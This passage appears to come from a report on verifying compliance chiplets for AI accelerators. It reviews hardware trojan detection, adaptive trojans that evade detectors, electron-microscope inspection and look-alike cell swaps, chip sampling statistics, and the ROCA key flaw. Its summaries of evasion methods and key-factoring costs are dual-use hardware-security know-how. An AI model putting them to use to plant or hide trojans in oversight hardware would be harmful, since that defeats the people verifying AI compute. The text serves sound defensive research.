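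Information-flow analysis traces which parts of a circuit can influence which others. Reviewers of a compliance chiplet could mark the signing key as secret and search for every path from it to an output. They could also mark the inputs the operator controls and search for paths to the count. Some of these paths must exist, since a signature depends on the key, and reviewers would need to examine those more closely.

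Formal verification proves that a design satisfies a stated rule for every possible input, including a 64-bit trigger value that a tester would need centuries to find. But reviewers have to choose a rule that the trojan would break. A counter that stops when it receives a secret signal still satisfies the rule that the count never goes down. To catch that trojan, reviewers would have to prove that the count rises by the correct amount after every operation.

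Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, in *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*, find that such checks do not scale well to large designs and generally cannot cover combinations of attacks. They also find no comprehensive standard platform for testing the security of AI accelerators. Both limits are reasons to prefer a small, separate compliance chiplet, which gives reviewers much less to examine than a circuit embedded in the accelerator.

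Machine-learned detectors look for wires that resemble parts of known trojans, for example because their values almost never change. These detectors usually need trusted designs to learn from, and a buyer may not have any that resemble the suspect block. Gaikwad and colleagues therefore train their detector on the suspect block itself. They insert many trojans of their own, label the wires in those trojans as malicious and label all other wires as normal. If the vendor has hidden a trojan, its wires will be mislabelled as normal, but the correctly labelled wires should greatly outnumber them.

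The program then groups suspicious wires into possible trojan circuits, which are more useful to a reviewer than a list of wires. This step cut false alarms by up to 92.85 per cent, but that figure does not measure how many trojans the detector missed.

### Tests against an attacker who adapts

Most published detectors have been tested on trojans that are easier to find than those a real attacker would build. *ATTRITION* (Gohil, Guo and colleagues, 2022) examined eight techniques for finding trojans that a foundry has added. Four are logic tests, which try to activate the trojan and produce a wrong output, and four are side-channel tests, which look for extra electrical activity. Their developers had measured the success of all eight against trojans with randomly chosen trigger wires.

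Gohil and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, training a program by scoring each of the many options it tried. The program scored well when it found wires that could all take their rare values at once but were unlikely to do so during a test. Training took about 12 hours on a single workstation. They then simulated 100 random and 100 adaptive trojans in each of eight designs, the largest with about 200,000 gates.

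The best logic test caught about 85 per cent of the random trojans but only about a quarter of the adaptive ones. All the logic tests combined caught 36 per cent of the adaptive trojans. The best side-channel test caught 55 per cent of the random trojans and 17 per cent of the adaptive ones. Triggers that depended on more wires were even harder to find.

The headline figures in *ATTRITION* are more dramatic than these results. Gohil and colleagues say their adaptive trojans were 47 times as successful as random ones against the best logic test, but 47 is the average of the ratios for the individual designs. On average, 75 per cent of adaptive trojans and 14 per cent of random ones escaped, a factor of about five. They also report that side-channel sensitivity was on average 211 times lower for their trojans, but nearly all of that comes from one encryption circuit. Without it, the average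 would be about three.

Another reason for caution is that Gohil and colleagues had to write their own versions of most of the detection techniques, and they limited each one to 24 hours of test generation. Even so, a fivefold difference is large enough to cast doubt on any detector that has been tested only on random trojans.

The techniques in *ATTRITION* check for changes made at the foundry, so the results do not directly measure how well a design review would work. But design review may have the same problem, since Gaikwad and colleagues evaluated their detector on trojans from Trust-Hub, a public collection that Gohil and colleagues criticise for containing randomly inserted trojans. It is unknown how the detector would perform against a vendor who had studied it.

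### Guarding the important wires

A designer can also make the layout harder to alter. Filling all the empty space would leave no room for extra gates, but the wiring needs some of that space, and A2 requires very little. *T-TER* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) instead surrounds each important wire with guard wires that leave no exposed surface, because a trojan like A2 has to connect to such a wire or run right beside it.

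They tested the idea on the layout of a chip with a processor and several specialised circuits. The guard wires completely covered all three groups of signals chosen for protection, including the processor's privilege setting and the bits of an encryption key. Filling 95 per cent of the places where gates can sit, the most that earlier researchers had found feasible, still left room for A2. The guard wires added less than 1 per cent to power use and signal delay. They also increased wiring density by less than 1 per cent for the two smaller groups, but by more for the encryption key, which involved more than a thousand wires.

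An attacker at the foundry could try to remove or rearrange the guard wires. Removing one would break an electrical connection that inspectors can test, and moving a whole set would change the interference between neighbouring wires. The hardest change to detect is a small detour in one guard wire that opens a gap for the trojan. Trippel and colleagues propose detecting it by sending a pulse down the wire and timing its reflection.

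By their formula, the smallest detour would delay the pulse by about two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) each way, which is less than the error in a single measurement. Their simulations suggest that repeating the measurement up to 14 times would reveal the detour with 95 per cent confidence. They did not demonstrate this on a manufactured chip.

The designer of a compliance chiplet might guard the wires that carry the count, the signing key and the command to stop the accelerator. This would not protect against dopant trojans, which add no wires, and it would fail if the designer overlooked an important signal. Trippel and colleagues also assume that tampering happens only during fabrication.

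### What AI has changed for reviewers

Much of a security review consists of listing what needs protection, listing possible attacks and writing tests. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan et al., 2026) surveys systems in which language models draft these lists and tests. Some systems also write the rules for formal verification or propose repairs. Engineers previously did most of this work by hand or with fixed sets of rules that experts had to maintain.

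Hasan and colleagues tried an automated workflow on the module of Nvidia's open-source Deep Learning Accelerator that passes configuration commands to the rest of the accelerator. The workflow found that the commands carry no information about the sender's privileges, then generated a test plan and simulated requests. The module forwarded 30 of 31 requests without checking whether the sender had permission. The remaining request went to an unused address.

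This may not be a vulnerability in a finished product, because another component could block unauthorised commands before they reach the module. It is also a missing check in published code, which is easier to find than a deliberately hidden trojan. Hasan and colleagues do not report how many flaws the workflow would miss or how it compares with human reviewers.

When a language model reports a flaw, reviewers can confirm it by simulation or formal proof, so they do not have to trust the model. A report of no flaws is much harder to interpret, because an attacker may have access to the same model and could revise a trojan until the model no longer detects it, much as Gohil and colleagues' program learned to avoid detection. Neither Gohil and colleagues nor Hasan and colleagues tested a language-model reviewer against such an attacker.

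### Why an untrusted designer is harder to check

If only the foundry is untrustworthy, the designer can compare sample chips with a correct layout. But a company that buys a block from an untrustworthy vendor has only a general description of what the block should do, as Gaikwad and colleagues explain. Measuring power use or delay does not help, because the vendor's design determines what counts as normal. Comparing one chip with another would reveal nothing either, because every copy would contain the same trojan. The vendor can also include a larger trojan with a more complex trigger than an attacker who has to fit one into a finished layout.

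| Entry point | What the attacker can use | What inspectors can compare the result with | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought-in block | The block's full design | Only a description of its functions | Reviewers have to think of the right rules to check |
| Insider or design software | The netlist and signal names | An earlier version, if someone independent kept one | The trojan may already be in that version |
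| File sent to the foundry | The shapes on each layer | The designer's layout | A small addition may escape electrical tests |
| Fabrication process | Dopants in existing transistors | The designer's layout and known dopant types | Inspection destroys the chip |

NIST's white paper reaches a similar conclusion by scoring different combinations of attackers. A designer, an integrator and a manufacturer working together receive the maximum threat score of 10. The score falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. These scores are judgements that rank the threats, so they do not show how much more dangerous a designer is. NIST reasons that the designer knows the circuit well enough to choose a rare trigger, while the manufacturer has to add hardware that inspectors can detect more easily. A2 weakens the point about added hardware, at least for electrical tests, but it does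 not remove the designer's advantage.

Collusion between attackers at the design company and the foundry would remove some of the obstacles that each faces alone. Trippel and colleagues rely on the foundry having little time to study a layout, since customers typically expect their chips in about three months. An accomplice at the design company could save the foundry time by identifying the important wires. The designer could also give inspectors a layout that already contains the trojan, so every sample would match it.

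Baker and colleagues describe checking whether a chip's scanned layout matches its published source code as an unsolved problem. A reliable method would expose a layout that didn't match the code, but it would not find a trojan in the code itself. To provide a reference for checking the code, two rival states could each write their own version from the same specification and compare the two using formal methods. A trojan in only one version would appear as a difference in behaviour. The states would have to pay for the design work twice, and the comparison would still miss any flaw in the shared specification.

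## Finding trojans in finished chips: the four-chip experiment and its 2026 reanalysis

Once the operator and the verifier agree on a layout, they must still check whether the foundry printed it. The most direct way is to open a finished chip, photograph its circuits with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the layout. Chip companies already use such methods to investigate failures and patent disputes. Until recently, there was little public evidence of how well these methods reveal small, deliberate changes. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested the comparison on four real chips.

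### Forty planted changes

The four chips were made using successive generations of manufacturing processes, known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. The number roughly indicates the smallest structure the process can reliably produce. Leading accelerators use much newer processes. Moos had designed the chips during a doctorate and arranged their manufacture, so the team had both the layouts and the chips.

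Because trojans could not be added to finished chips, Moos altered the layout files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023). Colleagues then searched for differences between the chips and the files without knowing what or where they were. This tests the comparison fairly, because a mismatch looks the same whether someone changed the chip or the file. It assumes, however, that the original layout was free of trojans.

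A layout consists mostly of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits from the foundry's library. Filler cells occupy the gaps and compute nothing. Each altered layout had ten changes. Four imitated an added circuit by showing a filler cell where the chip had a working one. The other six imitated a replaced circuit by showing a different working cell of the same size. In total, the four layouts had 40 changes among 3,410,580 cells, or about one in 85,000.

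The cells lie at the bottom of the chip, under many layers of wiring, so the searchers imaged them from the back. They milled the package open, etched away the silicon and took thousands of overlapping pictures with a scanning electron microscope, including 4,225 of the 65-nanometre chip. Working from the back avoids stripping the wiring layer by layer, but it still destroys the chip. Software then joined the pictures, corrected a slight distortion, lined them up with the layout and cut out an image of every cell.

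To find added cells, the software looked for vias (vertical connections between layers, which appear as bright dots) where the layout showed only filler. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell's image with a reference image of the same cell type. Some cell types looked too similar for this to work, so a second comparison used only the positions of the vias.

| Process | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Microscope time | Computing time |
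|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours | 2 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours | 3 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours | 5 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours | 4 hours |

The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes. They also raised 517 false alarms, about one for every 6,600 cells, and a person would have to check each one. Dust or debris spoiled the images of 161 cells. On the 28-nanometre chip, a single speck or hair could cover a whole row. Puschner and colleagues expect a clean room, a better microscope and better software to improve the results.

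All three misses were replaced cells on the newest chip. Finding three out of six is consistent with any true detection rate from about 12 to 88 per cent, so it does not give a reliable estimate. The changes were also easier to find than a real attacker's might be, because the team did not try to pick replacements that resembled the originals. Puschner and colleagues could not tell whether the misses came from cells that really do look alike or from poor images, and a better microscope would fix only the poor images.

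### Cells that look alike and compute opposites

Puschner, Moos and colleagues published the pictures and the altered layouts as *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs* for others to use. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) used them in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* to separate the two explanations. Three of the six researchers had also worked on the first study.

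They reduced each cell type to a map of its vias. For each type they took 50 images, lined them up and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them. Dust and noise fall in different places in different images, so the vote removes nearly all of them. They then laid the maps of two cell types over each other and calculated a similarity score:

$$S=\frac{\text{vias that match}}{\text{all distinct vias in the two cells}}$$

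In two versions of an OR gate, for example, 12 of 16 distinct vias matched, which gives a score of 0.75. A score of 1 means the patterns are identical. Dorschel and colleagues compared only cells of equal width, since a wider cell would not fit in the gap, and only cells with different functions, since swapping cells with the same function would not change what the circuit does.

They also built a new detector from the same maps. It checks whether another label would fit a cell better, whereas the original checked whether the cell looked wrong for its own label. This makes a stray bright spot that matches no cell type less likely to cause an alarm. The table gives the new detector's results on the 24 replaced cells from the first experiment.

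| Process | Average similarity | Identical pairs | Replaced cells found | False alarms, new detector | False alarms, original detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0.35 | 1 | 6 of 6 | 30 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 0.37 | 0 | 6 of 6 | Over 5,000 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 0.37 | 1 | 6 of 6 | 16 | 11 |
| 28 nm | 0.50 | 5 | 6 of 6 | 91 | 343 |

The new detector found the three cells that the original one had missed in the same images, so better analysis was enough to catch them. But at 65 nanometres the new detector raised many false alarms because it mistook bright specks for vias. The original detector handled those images well, so Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both.

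The identical pairs are a more serious problem because nearly all of them compute opposite results. Four of the five pairs in the 28-nanometre library consist of an inverter, which reverses its input, and a buffer, which passes its input unchanged. The fifth consists of an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when they are the same. The 90-nanometre pair is also an XOR and an XNOR. At 40 nanometres, the identical cells supply a constant 1 and a constant 0.

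Sharper pictures of the same kind would not help a via-based detector tell these pairs apart, because both cells in each pair have vias in the same places. To test the detector on swapped cells, Dorschel and colleagues labelled every cell image in the ten most similar pairs of each library as the other cell in its pair. At 28 nanometres, the detector missed a large share of the swaps in the five identical pairs, but did much better from the sixth pair on, where the patterns differed by a single via. The 65-nanometre library has no identical pairs, but with its poorer images the detector still missed about half the swaps in two of the ten pairs.

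Dorschel and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies largely in the cell libraries, and predict that it will get worse as processes shrink. The evidence for this prediction is limited, because they studied only one library at each size. The three older libraries had almost the same average similarity, so the trend depends entirely on the 28-nanometre library. They also cite a study of a 55-nanometre library that found no identical patterns, so the choice of library may matter as much as the size.

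### What the attacker was allowed to do

Both studies assume an honest design company and an attacker who acts after the design is finished. Dorschel and colleagues restrict the attacker further, to swapping one standard cell for another from the same library. An outsider who intercepted the layout file or a single foundry employee with access to it could do this, and the foundry would then make the altered chip as usual. The restriction excludes dopant changes and custom-made circuits. The researchers also considered only visual inspection, so they did not test whether electrical measurements would reveal the swaps.

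To show what a few swapped cells could do, Dorschel and colleagues prepared layouts of Ibex, an open-source processor core. They replaced three cells in a 65-nanometre version and two in a 28-nanometre version with look-alike cells that have the opposite function. The circuit that checks whether a program has permission to use protected resources then approved every request. Ibex is the core in OpenTitan, which Petrie and Aarne suggest as a starting point for a guarantee processor. On a compliance chiplet, such a swap could let ordinary software read the signing key or bypass secure boot.

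The researchers simulated the layouts without manufacturing the chips, and relied on the earlier pictures, which show the same types of cell. The trojan has no trigger and is always active, so a tester who requested a forbidden resource and received it would discover the fault immediately. Dorschel and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden trigger would require significantly more replacements.

The demonstration therefore shows that a harmful change can be invisible under the microscope, but not that it would pass an ordinary security test. A2, by contrast, passes functional tests but adds a circuit that a microscope might reveal. Baker and colleagues think that removing layers from selected parts of a chip may expose even analogue trojans like A2. To pass both inspections, an attacker would need a trojan that looked exactly like the approved layout and stayed inactive during testing, and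 neither experiment produced one.

### Leaving the look-alikes out

Designers can remove the identical pairs before they send the layout to the foundry. Standard design software accepts a list of cells it must not use and can usually build the same functions from other cells. Dorschel and colleagues excluded the nine cell types that make up the five identical pairs in the 28-nanometre library. This increased the area of their Ibex design by 0.013 per cent, its delay by 0.047 per cent and its power use by 0.022 per cent.

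An attacker can still use the excluded cells, because they remain in the foundry's library. But the approved layout no longer contains any cell that they match exactly, so a swap would leave at least one via out of place. Designers have to exclude both cells in a pair, because if they excluded only the XNOR gate, an attacker could still replace any XOR in the layout with an XNOR.

Checking a library also takes little effort. The slowest step, finding the vias in the 28-nanometre images, took 20 hours on a laptop, and a person then needed two to four hours to review the maps. Designers need to do this only once for each library. If the foundry gives them detailed drawings of its cells, they can skip the microscope. Dorschel and colleagues also suggest that foundries guarantee that no two cell types share a via pattern.

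For a compliance chiplet, this is one of the cheapest precautions if the parties take it early. A finished chip that contains look-alike cells will always have places where inspectors cannot tell the cells apart under the microscope. The dopant-sensitive imaging demonstrated by Sugawara and colleagues might distinguish some of them, but Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be costly and difficult over a whole chip.

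### How many chips inspectors must open

Since the inspection destroys the chip, inspectors can examine only a sample. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the chips are altered and an inspector who opens an altered chip has a chance $q$ of recognising it. By the same reasoning as for the random inspections described earlier, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen chips all fail to expose the attack is $(1-fq)^n$. For the inspectors to have a confidence $C$ of catching the attack, that chance must be no more than $1-C$. Taking logarithms gives the smallest sufficient sample:

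$$n=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-fq)}$$

The result has to be rounded up, and the formula assumes the sample is small compared with the whole batch. For 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives these numbers.

| Share of chips altered | $q=1$ | $q=0.5$ | $q=0.1$ | $q=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 299 | 598 | 2,995 | No sample is large enough |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 | 5,990 | 29,956 | No sample is large enough |

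For 99 per cent confidence and perfect recognition, the sample sizes would be 459 and 4,603 chips. For 95 per cent confidence, the sample size is approximately $3/(fq)$.

When $q$ is zero, the chance of missing the attack is $1^n$, which is 1 however large $n$ is. The formula breaks down because it divides by $\ln(1)$, which is zero. This would be the case for a trojan made entirely from identical-looking cells, so a verifier who relied on these images could open every chip and still not find it.

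The value of $f$ depends on how the attacker works. If the trojan is in the masks, every chip made from them has it, so $f$ is 1 and examining a single chip well is enough to find it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that international inspectors check a small number of randomly selected chips, which would suit this case but not one where the attacker used a second set of masks for a few wafers or slipped altered chips into a batch later. If 0.1 per cent of a fleet of 100,000 accelerators were altered, that would be 100 devices, which is too few to hide a training run the size of DeepSeek's but more than enough to steal a model.

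Poor recognition would also weaken the one-in-a-thousand check that Aarne and Petrie propose. If inspectors recognised only half of the altered chips they opened, the check's chance of exposing a batch of 1,000 compromised devices would fall from 63 to 39 per cent.

The formula treats each opened chip as an independent chance to find the trojan. This is reasonable if inspectors might miss it because of dust, which will probably fall somewhere else on the next chip, but not if they miss it because the altered cell looks like the approved one, as it will on every chip. An average detection rate of 50 per cent could mean that inspectors have an even chance of finding any trojan on each chip, or that they always find half of all possible trojans and never find the other half. Opening more chips helps only in the first case, and Puschner and colleagues' six replacements at 28 nanometres cannot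 show which case applies.

### Making the inspection smaller

Microscope time would soon become a constraint. Imaging the 28-nanometre chip took 36 hours. At that rate, one microscope would need about 15 months to image 299 chips and about 12 years to image 2,995. The examined area was just under one square millimetre, while an H100 measures about 814 square millimetres. If the time grew in proportion to area, imaging one H100 would take about three and a half years, and its much finer features would probably make the work even slower.

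A separate compliance chiplet would avoid most of this work because, as Petrie and Aarne note, it can be smaller and simpler than an accelerator. If the security circuits are on the accelerator die, Baker and colleagues suggest scanning only the known security module. They warn that the module could be a decoy with no real connection to the rest of the chip, so inspectors would also have to trace its connections. They would have to do the same for a chiplet, because one that matches its layout perfectly could still receive false data from the accelerator next to it.

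Inspectors should also image the memory that holds the chiplet's permanent start-up code. Baker and colleagues point out that firmware measures itself during secure boot, so malicious firmware could conceal its own changes. Images of that memory would let inspectors check the code without relying on the chip's own report.

The cost and coverage of an inspection also depend on when the inspectors take their sample. A bare chiplet from the foundry might cost a few dollars, while opening a finished package destroys an accelerator and its memory. At the $10,000 per package assumed earlier, opening 299 packages would cost about $3 million and opening 2,995 would cost about $30 million. Sampling at the foundry is cheaper but would miss a chiplet that the packager substituted later. A verifier could take most of its sample at the foundry and a smaller one from finished packages, accepting less confidence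 about the packaging stage.

#### Using an older process

The experiments support making the chiplet on an older process because inspection results were more reliable on older chips. With the original method, inspectors found every planted change on the three older chips, whose cell libraries had at most one identical pair each. The 90-nanometre chip took longer to image, however, at about 0.27 seconds per cell compared with 0.09 seconds for the 28-nanometre chip.

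Using an older manufacturing process would make the chiplet larger and slower. The 28-nanometre chip had about seven times as many cells per square millimetre as the 90-nanometre one, so a chiplet that occupied 10 square millimetres at 28 nanometres might need about 70 at 90. The ratio is only a rough guide because the chips had different designs. Older circuits would also have difficulty keeping up with an accelerator's memory traffic.

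One compromise would be to put the signing key, the operation count and the command to stop the accelerator on an older chip, and leave the fast encryption and data handling to a newer one. The parties could then inspect the older chip thoroughly. They would still need another way to check the newer chip, because it could send the older one false numbers to sign. Excluding look-alike cells weakens the case for going back as far as 90 nanometres, because it removes the known identical pairs at 28 nanometres with almost no drawback.

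#### Opening several copies at once

Imaging a chip from the back shows the cells but not the upper wiring, where an attacker could reroute a signal without changing any cell. To check the wiring, inspectors have to delayer the chip, removing its layers one by one and photographing each. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this work in parallel.

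Inspectors could use one copy of the chip per layer, strip each copy down to a different layer, and photograph them all at once. They could also photograph the same layer in several copies, which they would need to do anyway to remove noise. Or they could divide a single layer among many electron beams. Machines that write masks already use as many as 260,000 beams, but nobody has yet built a comparable microscope for inspecting chips. All three methods cost more because they require more equipment or destroy more chips.

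Photographing a different layer of each copy works well only if the copies are identical. Suppose a chip has 20 layers and the trojan changes one of them. If inspectors photograph one layer of each copy, they have at most a one-in-20 chance of looking at the right layer when they open an altered chip. With 1 per cent of chips altered, they would need 5,990 chips instead of 299. The method therefore suits a trojan in the masks, but inspectors looking for a few altered chips in a large batch would have to photograph every layer of each chip they open.

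Once inspectors know that the chip matches its layout, they still have to show that the layout matches the logic the parties reviewed. They could reconstruct the logic from the layout, or run the original design software again and compare the results. Baker and colleagues note that this software does not always produce the same layout twice, and cite an estimate that a modern chip design uses 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. A small chiplet should need far fewer.

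### Checking chips without destroying them

Methods that leave the chip intact could cover the whole fleet instead of a sample. The oldest one measures a chip's electrical fingerprint. Testers give many chips the same inputs, record their power use and signal delays, and look for any that differ. They can then delayer a few of the measured chips to confirm they have no trojans, and use those chips' fingerprints as the reference for the rest.

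Ordinary variation between chips limits how much fingerprints can reveal. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Backside Optical Imaging* notes that a trojan added during manufacture can affect timing and power less than normal manufacturing variation does. *EVHA* (2022) says attackers can design trojans with fewer and fewer gates. A2's trigger and the low detection rates in Gohil and colleagues' tests are consistent with this. Fingerprints might expose a large or careless addition, but a normal fingerprint is weak evidence that a chip is clean.

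An ordinary X-ray machine can show the size of a die and the position of the wires around it, but it reveals little about the circuits because silicon is nearly transparent to its X-rays. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes X-ray ptychography, which can reconstruct a chip's transistors without damaging the chip. The technique needs a building-sized particle accelerator, such as the Swiss Light Source. Few of these exist, so it could not check every device, and someone might swap or alter a chip in transit. The parties to a treaty could escort a few disputed chips together, and might prefer this method if they wanted to keep the chips as evidence.

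Infrared inspection is much cheaper. Silicon becomes transparent to light at wavelengths of around 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres, and an ordinary digital camera can detect some of that light without its infrared filter. Huang shines this light through the back of a chip and photographs the reflections from the lowest layer of metal, using exposures of several seconds. The method works on a chip already soldered to a circuit board, as long as the back of the silicon is exposed.

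The infrared images are too coarse to show individual logic gates. Huang's sharpest images were about 1.1 micrometres per pixel, while a typical gate in a 28-nanometre process is about 0.8 micrometres tall. But the images do show the number and position of the main blocks, and are sharp enough to measure a memory block to within a few rows or columns, even on a newer chip. Infrared inspection could therefore reveal a substituted die or a large extra circuit, but not the swapped cells in the Ibex demonstration.

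*Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (2016) describes placing a silicon hemisphere against the back of the chip as a lens to get sharper infrared images, but still calls the combination of resolution and speed extremely challenging. Designers can also make the cells easier to see. According to Dorschel and colleagues, the optical study of backside imaging, which reports that it can detect replaced or rearranged cells, relies on filler cells with added optical features. The designer would have to include these from the start.

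Huang proposes combining infrared images with a self-test. The chip would calculate a checksum, a short number that depends on the state of its circuits during both normal operation and testing. A trojan that changed those circuits would need extra hardware to fake the right checksum. Huang roughly estimates that, in a 28-nanometre process, faking a checksum with a few bits of stored state would take several square micrometres of added circuitry, enough to alter the reflected light. This estimate has no experiment behind it, and an attacker might spread the additions over the chip to make them harder to see.

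The position of the compliance device determines whether inspectors could use this method in a data centre. A chip on a plug-in card may have its back exposed, so an inspector could photograph it during a visit. A chiplet under a memory stack would have other dies and their metal layers above it, so inspectors would need to photograph it before assembly. Retrofitted devices are therefore easier for the verifier to check, although the operator can also reach them more easily.

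For monitoring devices attached to AI chips, Baker and colleagues suggest scanning the devices and taking apart a random sample. Inspectors could use infrared imaging for the scan and keep electron microscopes for the sample. But the scan conflicts with the tamper-responsive enclosures that a compliance device may also need. Huang developed the infrared method for people who want to inspect their own chips, and observes that vendors who do not trust their users put tamper protection ahead of inspection. A mesh or resin that keeps out an operator's tools would also block an inspector's camera, so inspectors would have to photograph each chip before it was sealed and rely on the enclosure after that.

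## One vendor's flaw in millions of devices, and secrets split across vendors: ROCA and Myst

Photographs of a chip can show that the foundry followed the approved layout, but a chip that matches its layout may still produce weak keys. In January 2017, researchers at Masaryk University and two partner institutions found this problem in security chips from the German company Infineon. The flaw, known as ROCA, came from a shortcut in Infineon's own software and reached identity cards, computers and login devices around the world without anyone attacking the supply chain.

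### How a shortcut weakened the keys

RSA keys are among the most common signing keys. To make a key pair, the chip picks two large secret prime numbers, multiplies them and publishes the product. Anyone who can factor the product into the two primes can calculate the private key and sign in the owner's name. If the chip picked the primes at random, factoring the product is far beyond today's computers at ordinary key lengths.

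Finding large primes is slow on a small chip, so Infineon's library built them to a pattern. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, worked out that every prime had the form

$$p = kM + (65537^a \bmod M)$$

where $M$ is a known number, fixed for each range of key lengths, and only $k$ and $a$ vary. Because $M$ is nearly as large as the prime itself, little is left to chance. In a 512-bit key, each prime is 256 bits long but contains only 99 bits of randomness. The method resembles a published one for smart cards, except that the published method picks a new random value where Infineon always used 65537. That version does not have the flaw.

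| Key length | Time on one processor core | Cost on rented computers | Cost of electricity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 1.9 hours | $0.06 | $0.002 |
| 1,024 bits | 97 days | $76 | $1.78 |
| 2,048 bits | 141 years | $40,305 | $944 |
| 4,096 bits | 1.3 billion years | $366 billion | $8.6 billion |

These are worst cases at 2017 prices, and the average is half as much. Nemec and colleagues broke randomly chosen 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys. For 2,048 bits, they broke 24 keys chosen because those keys needed few attempts, and extrapolated from the results. The work divides easily among computers, so 1,000 cores would need at most 51 days for a 2,048-bit key.

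The attacker needs only the public key. A compliance scheme would probably expose every chiplet's public key, since verifiers need a list of the genuine ones. If 2,048 chiplets had 2,048-bit keys from this library, working out all the private keys would cost an average of about $41 million on rented computers, or about $1 million in electricity for someone who already owned the machines. A state could easily afford either, and the attack would leave no damaged enclosure for an inspector to find.

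### Why certified chips carried the flaw

Infineon's library was in products certified under FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the US standard, and at a high level of Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing security products. Nemec and colleagues say that Infineon supplied the library only as compiled code, without the source, even for certification. They also criticise the certification scoring for giving a product extra credit if its design is hard for attackers to obtain. The affected chips date from 2012 or earlier, so the flaw went unnoticed for about five years.

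Ordinary tests could not reveal the flaw because every weak key signed and decrypted correctly. The researchers found the pattern by exporting many keys from Infineon's cards, dividing them by small primes and examining the remainders. They then wrote a test that recognises an affected key in microseconds. It missed none of three million affected keys and raised no false alarms on a million others. Both owners checking their keys and attackers choosing targets could use the test.

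The parties to an agreement could run similar statistical tests on the published keys of their chiplets. This would catch a flaw that leaves a visible pattern in the keys, but not one like the dopant trojan in Intel's random-number generator, which can leave the generator's output looking random.

### Which products were affected, and how replacement went

Other companies built Infineon's chips into their own products, which makes the affected chips hard to count. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017), in *ROCA*, confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the true number might be 100 to 1,000 times higher. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) puts the total at a billion chips or more. Affected products include identity documents in Estonia, Slovakia, Spain, Taiwan and Brazil, and security modules in Lenovo,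 HP, Toshiba and Fujitsu computers.

Those modules, called Trusted Platform Modules or TPMs, are the existing devices most similar to a compliance chiplet. A TPM sits on a computer's circuit board and signs statements about the software the computer has started. Of the 41 laptop models that Nemec and colleagues tested, 10 had a TPM that produced vulnerable keys. An attacker who worked out a TPM's attestation key could run altered software and still sign a statement that the software was unaltered.

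Estonia recovered fairly quickly because its cards contained a second kind of cryptography. About 800,000 cards had the flaw, and people used them to log in and sign documents at nearly 5,000 public and private services. The researchers told Infineon about the flaw on 1 February 2017. According to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017), Estonia learned of it from the researchers on 30 August. The authority later concluded that both the vendor and the international warning systems had failed it.

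In late October, Estonia released an update that moved the cards from RSA to elliptic-curve cryptography, another public-key system that the chips already supported. On 3 November it suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards. Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* estimates that physically replacing the cards would have taken at least a year, because the state would have had to choose, program, certify and buy new ones before handing any out. Estonia already had a remote update system, which it had used to correct badly coded certificates, but it could not at first handle so many cards at once.

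By the end of March 2018, owners had renewed 494,000 cards, or 95 per cent of those in electronic use, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018). The government revoked the certificates of nearly 300,000 others. It knew of no case in which anyone had exploited the flaw.

Computer makers released firmware updates for TPMs, but many smart cards were harder to repair because they store the library in read-only memory. Nemec and colleagues expected shops to keep selling vulnerable cards for several years.

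A compliance chiplet from a single maker would carry the same risk, and rival states would find it harder to manage than Estonia did. Infineon knew about a weakness in Estonia's identity cards for about seven months before Estonia did. If the only maker of compliance chiplets were in one of the states under inspection, that state might learn of a flaw long before the others and use it in the meantime. A maker could also plant a weakness and, if anyone found it, call it an attempt to save time.

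Manufacturing can also introduce mistakes. Parsovs (2020), in *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*, reports that a separate manufacturing flaw put corrupted public keys into some Estonian certificates. In one case, this allowed full recovery of a private key.

### Cryptography that cannot be changed later

How well a chiplet could recover from such a flaw depends on which part contains it.

| Part | Can it change after manufacture? | If it proves unsafe |
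|---|---|---|
| Start-up code in permanent memory | No | Retire the chip or rely on other evidence |
| Keys in one-time fuses | Only if the designer left spare fuses | Switch to a spare key |
| Encryption circuits | No, except on reconfigurable logic | Run another algorithm as software, more slowly |
| Firmware | Yes, with the required signatures | Install an update |
| Attestation key | Yes, if the chip can generate a new one | Generate and certify a new key |

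The start-up code is the most difficult part because it checks the signatures on everything else. If it recognises only one signature algorithm and someone breaks that algorithm, the parties could write a repair, but an attacker could also sign a fake one that the start-up code would accept. The designer can avoid this by including two unrelated algorithms from the start and requiring a valid signature from each.

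Petrie and Aarne suggest running some or all of the guarantee processor's logic on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the owner can reconfigure after manufacture. Even the encryption circuits could then be replaced. They also think an FPGA's regular structure might make it easier to inspect, and that loading different but equivalent configurations would make many hardware trojans impractical. But whoever controls the configuration also controls the circuit, so the configuration would need the same protection as the firmware.

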